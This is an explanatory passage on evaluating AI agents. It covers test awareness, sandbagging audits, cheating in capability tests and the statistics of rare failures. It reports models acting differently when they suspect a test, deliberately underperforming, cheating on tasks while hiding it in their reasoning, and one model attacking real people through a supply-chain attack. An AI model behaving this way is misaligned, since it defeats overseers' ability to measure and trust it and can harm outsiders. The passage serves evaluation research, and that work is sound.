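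A released product can also receive test messages, so telling a model that it is deployed doesn't settle whether it is being tested. Telling the researchers' trained model that it was deployed lowered the symbol's rate on MMLU only from 99.7 to 98.3 percent, while telling it that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate to 0.1 percent.

There is little direct evidence of deployment awareness so far. Schoen and Nitishinskaya searched samples of real traffic for reasoning about grading or oversight. They confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT turns. None of the confirmed samples showed a model aware that it was in real use. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that is sure it is talking to a customer has no particular reason to write about tests.

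### Does awareness change behaviour?

Several experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research describes work in which removing remarks about testing from a model's reasoning increased covert harmful behaviour, and inserting them reduced it. Hobbhahn also describes Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which turning down internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

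Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026). They also inserted and removed remarks about testing, but they used open reasoning models. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, these changes had at most small effects on the models' answers.

Two recent experiments changed the prompt. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that simply telling OpenAI's agents about the evaluation made no significant difference. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent.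 The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

These experiments don't all measure the same thing:

| What changed | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks in the reasoning | OpenAI o3 | Covert bad behaviour rose without them and fell with them |
| Remarks in the reasoning | Open reasoning models | Small effects at most |
| Internal features | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less awareness, more misbehaviour |
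| A statement in the prompt | OpenAI's agents | No significant change |
| A statement in the prompt | Claude Fable 5.2 | Much less cheating |

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between the interventions. Deleting a model's remark about being tested may not remove its recognition of the test, as the weak link between remarks and probe scores suggests. Knecht and colleagues' result therefore does not rule out a large effect of unspoken awareness. The Sonnet 4.5 result may overstate the effect of awareness. A customer who claims to be the managing director and asks for the staff code is also "suspicious content", so an agent with that feature turned down might be easier to fool whether or not it thought about tests.

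The open models and o3 received much the same treatment but responded differently. The difference most likely comes from the models and the tasks, since an agent's covert actions may depend more on who is watching than answers to questions do. The effect also changed between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so a small effect in one model is weak evidence that the effect will be small in its successor.

Comparing runs with and without a remark about being tested won't show whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour. An obvious attack makes an agent both more suspicious and more likely to refuse, so suspicious runs would look safer even if the suspicion had no effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, made a different indirect check on two small models after harmful training. Their behaviour changed no less on the questions that looked most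 like tests than on the others, although Kaplan doesn't rule out an effect of awareness.

Even when a model's bad behaviour and its remarks about grading or oversight decline together, the result can be hard to interpret. In a test that tempts o3 to falsify logs, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of runs between the end of capabilities training and release. Bad behaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent over the same period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model had started to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

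### Why the bias can run either way

People usually worry that a model that suspects it is being tested will behave better than it would with real customers, but it can also behave worse, in at least two ways.

A model that believes it is being tested may decide that nobody can get hurt. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through software they trusted, which is known as a supply-chain attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that the targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks, and the researchers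 advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says everything is simulated.

A model can also misjudge what the test rewards. An agent might take a safety test for a test of obedience and hand over the code because "Test Customer" asked politely. Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Naming the right purpose and naming a wrong one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. Whether a model knows it is being tested may therefore matter less than what it thinks the test is for.

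A simple formula shows the possible size of the bias. Let s be the share of test runs in which the agent suspects a test, f₁ its failure rate when it does, and f₀ its failure rate when it doesn't:

measured rate = s × f₁ + (1 − s) × f₀

Suppose the agent's leak rate is 8 percent when it does not suspect a test (f₀), and it suspects a test half the time. The measured rate is 5 percent if suspicion makes the agent careful and lowers its leak rate to 2 percent (f₁), or 11 percent if suspicion makes it careless and raises f₁ to 14 percent. Now suppose the retailer replaces the careful agent with a new version that has the same f₀ and f₁ but suspects a test 90 percent of the time. The measured rate falls from 5 to 2.6 percent, and the retailer thinks the new version is safer, although only the frequency of suspicion has changed.

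The same problem arises in a dispute over the Mythos 5 incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the evaluation.

### What to run and what to report

The most useful experiment for the retailer needs only a chat window. Staff send each of the 200 messages twice, once from "Test Customer" with order 00000 and once from a plausible name with a working order, starting a new chat each time. Suppose 3 messages succeed from the test account and 11 from the plausible one, with 2 succeeding from both. Ten messages succeeded from only one account, and for 9 of them it was the plausible one. If the account made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2 percent of the time. The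 retailer should also swap one plausible name for another, since almost any edit can change some replies.

The plausible account removes only one clue, and the messages may still read like attacks from a red team. Tests built from real conversations can remove more. The retailer can also tell the agent in some runs that the test concerns security and in others that it concerns helpfulness. A large difference between the two sets of runs would mean that the agent's guesses about the test are affecting the result.

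After both real and test chats, staff should ask the agent whether it thought the chat was a test, and report how often it says yes for each kind. They should separately count the chats in which it brings this up unprompted, record what it thought the test was for, and check the judge's labels as they would for successful attacks.

An evaluator with access to the model's internals can steer it towards and away from awareness of being tested and measure the failure rate at several strengths. Steering in random directions at the same strengths serves as a control. Someone also has to read the replies, because steering can break the model, and an empty reply may be scored as harmless. Most outside evaluators don't have this access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need it, and that governments and independent testers may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control without it.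 A probe can supplement these checks if it has worked on a positive control with the same kind of awareness, but a low probe score should not count as proof that the model was unaware of the test.

An evaluation report should state how often awareness occurs and estimate its effect on the failure rate, including the direction and uncertainty of that effect. Anthropic reports that awareness shaped a choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts but, as cheema complains, doesn't estimate this effect, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the misbehaviour rate up or down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does list among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

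If the retailer's two accounts give 1.5 and 5.5 percent, the retailer should publish both figures and plan around the higher one, without treating it as an upper limit. If the agent suspects a test in nearly every run no matter what the staff change, they can still report the leaks they found, but they should not present a low rate as evidence about real customers until they have a test the agent is less likely to recognise.

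## Checking for underperformance and cheating by the model

The retailer also needs to know what its agent can do, because an attacker who gets past the agent's refusals can use every ability it has. Before connecting the agent to more customer records, staff give it 40 puzzles. In each, it has to work out an invented customer's home address from scraps of order data. It solves 10, or 25 percent.

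A capability score like this is usually a lower bound. The agent may have failed the other 30 because it couldn't do them, but it may also have run out of tokens, lacked a working search tool, refused to look for a private address, or held back because it suspected a test. The score can also be too high if the agent found the answers somewhere instead of working them out.

### Raising the budget

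Testers normally limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Until late 2025 the limit rarely mattered much, because most models got stuck long before they reached it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that newer models solved about 8 percent of its cybersecurity tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10.

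A low token limit affects long tasks most, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

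Extra tokens help much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the token limits on seven benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, though the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. That increase is less than double, but even scaled up to a tenfold increase, the gain would be only about 1 point.

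To decide whether a score has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare it at the limit and at half the limit:

growth = [score(limit) − score(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Growth in the success rate counts as weak if it is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points for the last doubling. By this rule, all ten models tested on AISI's set of short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The rule is less informative on small tests. FrontierMath had 12 problems with five runs each per condition, so one extra success adds 1.7 points, which is already above the 0.3-point threshold. A curve therefore counts as flat only if no run first succeeded in the second half of its budget.

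A flat curve may also reflect how the test was set up. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, extra tokens added almost nothing, but letting models submit more than one answer raised the share of runs that reached a good score by 14.2 points. Part of that gain comes from crediting the best answer in each run. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, HealthBench scores fell more than any others, because models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. As with attack rates over many tries, only someone who can recognise a success gets the full benefit of multiple answers.

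Testers can reuse the same runs for different points on the curve. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replays completed runs and cuts them off at a lower spending cap, so the comparison uses the same model and the same work, although an agent that knew it had less to spend might have worked differently. To choose the limit, AISI and the security firm Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success, which falls at first and then rises as more of the money goes to runs that won't succeed. The lowest point is a sensible budget for routine tests, but an attacker after something valuable may spend well past it.

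### Testing without refusals

A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. They also made a version that almost never refused but kept its ability on general benchmarks.

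Developers call such a version "helpful-only". Anthropic used one to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The released model refused the tasks, so its results did not measure its ability. The helpful-only version tried them but performed well below the level needed. Few customers can get a helpful-only version, so the retailer would have to ask the model's developer to run the puzzles on one. At least, staff should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

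### What audits for sandbagging can detect

**Sandbagging** is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. A model might sandbag if a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. As *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, sandbagging is hard to detect because it is defined relative to the model's real ability, which the tester may not know.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, got round this by building models whose real ability they knew. One team prepared five models. Two were "password-locked", meaning they did well on certain tests if the prompt contained a password and otherwise performed like a weaker model. The other three were benign, but two had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. A second team then had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the first team had made the models.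 It had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, and another 80 in which it could also train them.

| Model | What it really did | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one cybersecurity test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
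| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors correctly classified one of the five models without training and two with it. The rules required at least 90 percent for a sandbagger and at most 50 percent for a benign model, which probably pushed the auditors' figures towards the extremes. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

Reading transcripts failed on Cedar because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Trying different prompts was no better, since some prompts raised the benign models' scores by as much as the sandbaggers'. Probes for deception pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

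The most useful method was training a model on a single correct worked example from a test. It restored Cedar's performance. The auditors didn't have time to try it on Oak, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity test by about 35 points. A gain doesn't prove that a model was hiding ability, however, because Baobab, which was hiding nothing, gained 10 points on science questions. The size of the gain can also mislead, since the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, far less than training would have. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train away possible underperformance before measuring ability, whether or not they can show that it was deliberate.

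These results may overstate how well training recovers hidden abilities, since a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one with its own reasons for holding back. They may also understate how useful transcripts are for detecting sandbagging, because the two sandbaggers had learned to underperform directly, without needing to reason about it. The study used one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a practice round, which is too few to provide a general detection rate.

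Password-locked models are still useful as positive controls. If a tester's methods can't recover the hidden ability of a locked model, then failing to find sandbagging in another model with those methods is weak evidence that the other model isn't sandbagging. The tester also needs to try the methods on benign models to learn how large a performance gain is normal.

Developers often rely on reading transcripts. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 random transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort. The sample mixed the final model with two partly trained versions and a helpful-only one. Anthropic also reports that it found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Opus 5. Checks like these would probably catch a model that makes obvious deliberate mistakes or writes about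 its plan, but passing them is weak evidence that a model doesn't behave like Cedar.

### Separating deliberate underperformance from weak elicitation

If a larger budget and a better search tool raise the agent's score from 10 puzzles to 16, the most likely explanation is that the first test was poorly set up. The score of an agent that was deliberately underperforming should depend less on its tools and more on what the agent thinks the score will be used for.

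Testers can check for underperformance by changing the stated purpose of a task but not the task itself. In *Propensities Please*, models answer the same questions with and without a note saying the questions are part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The models also receive a motive for underperforming, so the comparison shows whether a model would hold back if it had a reason to, not whether it did so on a particular test. The retailer can reuse its check for test awareness, presenting the puzzles once as a privacy-risk test and once as helpdesk practice, without supplying a motive. If the agent solves 6 in one case and 16 in the other, and open refusals don't explain the gap, a lack of ability can't explain the lower score.

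If the model writes out its reasoning, testers can also change it. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 cases of underperformance. In 2,402 of them, the model's reasoning discussed the evaluation, and replacing that reasoning with clean reasoning restored the correct answer. This is good evidence that the reasoning caused the failure, unless the clean version supplied an answer the model could not have reached. The method doesn't work on a model like Cedar, which underperforms without writing about it.

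A multiple-choice score well below chance can be another sign of deliberate underperformance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from the tests psychologists use to catch patients who fake memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 12 or fewer is about 1 in 1,000, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks B will score about 25 percent if the correct answers are evenly spread, so a chance-level score doesn't rule out sandbagging.

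### Scores inflated by cheating

In July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal by an unintended shortcut. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. An automated monitor reviewed 475 runs of each of five models and found that all five had attempted to cheat, though none had been told to.

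The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* report the same cheating rates from an AISI chart: 14.1 percent of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol is seven runs, which could easily be chance.

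AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor misses some cases. If the monitor caught four in five, for example, GPT-5.4's true rate would be nearly 18 percent. This assumes that false alarms are rare, which AISI tried to ensure by revising the monitor several times. The rates also include failed attempts to cheat. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and they know of no result inflated by successful cheating.

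Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 percent of its cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of it in 40 percent of cases.

Cheating can make a capability score almost meaningless. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, and scored the same data in three ways:

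| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR scored the runs with cheating in three ways and doesn't consider any of the results a robust measurement. Its usual method, counting cheating as failure, underestimates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as successes credits the model with solving problems that it avoided. METR adds that the wording of the task and the prompts around it can affect how often a model cheats.

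Permissive conditions can also let a test affect the outside world, as they did when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* lists unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with open internet access and some safety filters off, though AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

### Reviewing transcripts and rescoring

The retailer can look for underperformance and cheating in the same review:

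1. Before the test, write down which actions are allowed, and have a person solve each task within those rules using the agent's tools. AISI found that some of the runs in its August report had misconfigured instructions, and it suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules.
2. Log every action, the tokens used and the reason each run ended.
3. Have an automated monitor flag refusals, broken tools, exhausted budgets, signs of holding back and possible cheating.
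4. Read every success, or at least every flagged one and all those on the hardest tasks. Also read a random sample of the unflagged runs, including failures, as when validating a judge.
5. Give each run one label: honest success, cheating, refusal, technical failure or ordinary failure.
6. Fix the cause and run the affected tasks again. If a run hit the token limit, continue it from where it stopped, since a fresh start would give the agent a second try.
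7. Check the ordinary failures for sandbagging by changing the stated purpose of the test, or by training on one worked example if the developer allows it.
8. Publish the original score, the score with cheating counted as failure, and the score after the reruns.

When staff review the 40 puzzles, they find that the agent copied three of its ten answers from a solutions file somebody had left in the order database. Of the 30 failures, 6 were refusals and 8 hit the token limit.

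| Label | Puzzles | Solved after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 7 | 7 (not rerun) |
| Cheating | 3 | 2, with the file removed |
| Refusal | 6 | 3, on a helpful-only version |
| Token limit | 8 | 4, with ten times the tokens |
| Ordinary failure | 16 | 0 (not rerun) |

Counting cheating as failure lowered the score from 25 percent to 17.5 percent, and the reruns then raised it to 40 percent. The retailer should use the 40 percent figure, which is still a lower bound, when it decides which records to connect, because an attacker who gets past the refusals may also have plenty of tokens.

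## How many trials a claim about rare failures needs

The retailer's agent has so far failed often enough for staff to count the failures, but some failures should be much rarer. Suppose the agent gives out a stranger's delivery address in one chat in a million. The chance of seeing this even once in 1,000 test chats is about 0.1 percent, but a billion real chats would produce about 1,000 such leaks. Differences between models are also hard to see when failures are rare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) notes that accuracies of 99.9 and 99.999 percent both look nearly perfect, though over a million requests the first means 1,000 failures and the second means 10.

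### What a clean test rules out

If n tests are independent and each has the same chance p of failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 percent chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of passing all of them.

To find out what a clean test does rule out, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have been surprising. The usual standard for surprising is a 5 percent chance:

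(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58 percent, compared with 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, from the exact formula.

The 0.57 percent figure is a 95 percent upper confidence bound, meaning that a model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95 percent of such tests. The probability that the true rate is below 0.57 percent is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. The bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95 percent interval, which allows for errors in both directions, has an upper end of 0.71 percent, so a report should state which it uses.

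The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. One failure in 520 prompts raises the one-sided bound to about 0.91 percent.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

Suppose the retailer could live with an address leak in one chat in 2,000 but not in one in 1,000, and wants to know which rate it has. The evidence from a clean test is the likelihood ratio, the chance of a clean result at the bad rate divided by its chance at the acceptable rate:

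Λ₀ = [(1 − p_bad) / (1 − p_acceptable)]ⁿ

For 520 tests, this ratio is 0.594/0.771, or 0.77. If the retailer initially considered the two rates equally likely, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher one from 50 to about 44 percent. If the rates were instead 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the ratio would be 0.073, and the probability would fall from 50 to 7 percent.

Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are useful, but how useful depends on how common the failure is. The table gives the number of independent clean tests needed to meet each of several standards. In the last three rows, the alternative is a failure rate half as high.

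| Standard | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of this rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right factor depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, a developer releases a system when the probability that it is unsafe, times the harm from releasing an unsafe system, is no greater than the probability that it is safe, times the harm from a needless delay. If an unsafe release is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay and the starting odds are even, the odds that the system is unsafe must fall by a factor of 100 before release.

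For very rare failures, no practical number of tests is enough. With a limit of 100,000 tests, a clean result cannot halve the odds of a failure rate below about one in 72,000. This assumes a fixed scoring rule. A judge that also counted near misses would record a higher rate, which would be easier to measure but would no longer be the rate of the original failures alone.

Kaur also calculates that at a failure rate of 1 percent, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a run with one failure. Both results favour a rate of 0.5 percent over a rate of 1 percent. A rate of 1 percent would produce about five failures in 520 prompts and a rate of 0.5 percent would produce about three, so a single failure fits the lower rate better. If the lower rate is kept at half the higher one, one failure in 520 counts against the model only when the higher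 rate is below about 0.27 percent.

Comparing two models takes more data than checking one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23 percent.

### Attacks that break safe and unsafe systems alike

An attempt by a skilled attacker can provide much more evidence than one from a fixed list if the attacker succeeds much more often against unsafe systems than against acceptable ones. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀) for a failed campaign and q₁/q₀ for a successful one.

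| q₁ | q₀ | A failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by | A successful campaign multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Kaur chose these rates as illustrations. The attacker breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems in every row, but in the last row it breaks safe systems just as often, so the result provides no evidence. Five failed campaigns in the second row divide the odds by 7.6, a smaller reduction than one failed campaign produces in the first row. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that one campaign, if the choice were between failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000.

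An attacker with a very large budget or a lenient judge can belong in the second row, because safe systems then fail almost as often as unsafe ones.

To estimate q₁, testers need an unsafe system as a positive control. Suppose the retailer runs ten campaigns against a deliberately weakened agent and nine succeed. The 95 percent interval for q₁ runs from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. At the lower end, with q₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign against the real agent divides the odds that it is unsafe by only 2, rather than by 9 as the observed 90 percent success rate would imply. Ten campaigns are therefore enough to show that the attacker can find the flaw, but too few to determine precisely how much a failed campaign should lower the odds.

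Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a system that the testers know to be acceptable. If they have none, they can use the highest plausible value, which will understate the evidence from a failed campaign. The measured q₁ will be too high if the real system behaves better when it suspects a test and the control does not. Kaur observes that AI laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report how often their tests succeed on those controls.

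### When many tests count as few

The sample sizes above assume independent tests, but people usually write test prompts in families, such as twenty-five wordings of one request. If a model refuses one wording, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra wording adds less information than a new request would. The standard correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

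Kaur calls this a first-order heuristic and warns against putting the 153 into the exact formula. The better method is a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family. With the same correlation, it gives an upper bound of about 1.2 percent for a clean run of 520 prompts. That is twice the bound for independent prompts, but well below the 2 percent that the rule of three gives for 153. By this method, the model that fails once in 1,000 prompts passes about 77 percent of the time instead of 59. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a clean run because every result is the same, so they have to take it from an earlier test in which some prompts caused failures.

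Sampling several replies to each prompt creates the same problem. Anthropic reported in its Claude 2 model card that 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95 percent interval for the share of prompts is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Kaur points out that readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience.

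In an adaptive campaign, each message depends on the replies to earlier ones, so a hundred messages from one expert count as a single trial. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) similarly treats a whole task, which may take several rounds, as the unit for assessing a language model. To run a second trial, the tester has to start again with a new operator or random seed and no notes from the first.

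Suppose the retailer's search program makes ten fresh attempts to get the staff code, each with 500 messages, and all ten fail. The upper bound on the chance that another attempt would succeed is 26 percent. If staff counted the 5,000 messages as independent trials, they would report a bound of 0.06 percent, more than 400 times lower.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting treats a query that nearly caused a leak in the same way as one that never could. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate each query's own failure probability and use the highest ones to predict what a larger set of queries would contain. Their method has six steps:

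1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate each query's failure probability p, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the model's probability of writing one particular harmful reply.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, estimate S, the share of queries that score at least as high.
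5. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln S = aψ + b.
6. Extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score back to a probability. The result is a forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 makes the retailer's agent leak the staff code once in 10,000 replies, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 1,000 replies. Between the two, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln p falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, reaching about 3.9 for the riskiest query in 100,000. That query would leak the code about 2 percent of the time. A test that sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have found no leaks.

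Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their sample sizes, 72 percent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

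Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

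Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) set out the method's two assumptions in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The highest scores must continue along a straight line, and the sample must include the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. In their tests on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. The score was the chance that a reply began with an offensive word, so the size of the error may differ for leaks or dangerous instructions.

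A rare type of query can violate the second assumption. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, users tried to get a password out of a model, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts contains none of these attacks about 87 percent of the time, while a set of 891 contains at least one about 94 percent of the time. When the sample contains none, the line fitted to it describes only the ordinary prompts.

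Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. They recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

### Sampling from a less safe version

Forecasts like these need a failure probability for every query, and estimating a small one by brute force can take thousands of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number by sampling from a version of the model that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The procedure is as follows:

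1. Make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal activity associated with refusals.
2. Using a small share of the queries, choose how strongly to weaken it and how to blend it with the original, so that the estimates vary as little as possible.
3. Sample k replies to each query from the unsafe version and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
4. Weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Add up the weights and divide by k.

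In symbols, with h(xᵢ) equal to 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p_original(xᵢ) / p_unsafe(xᵢ)

Suppose 200 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 4,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 200/500 × 1/4,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, the tester would have only a 5 percent chance of seeing a failure.

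In the experiments, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For the brute-force runs, Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B without any jailbreak. The model's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but 74 percent drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000. Judging errors may account for some of these.

Importance sampling gives too low an estimate if the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, because the sample will probably contain no examples of that failure. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which the retailer doesn't have.

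*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, and one in ten of those produces a much longer one, two more such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 queries. But the study covered only overlong and repetitive replies, which are easy to score by degree, whereas a reply normally either leaks a code or doesn't. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, so the paper presents its results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

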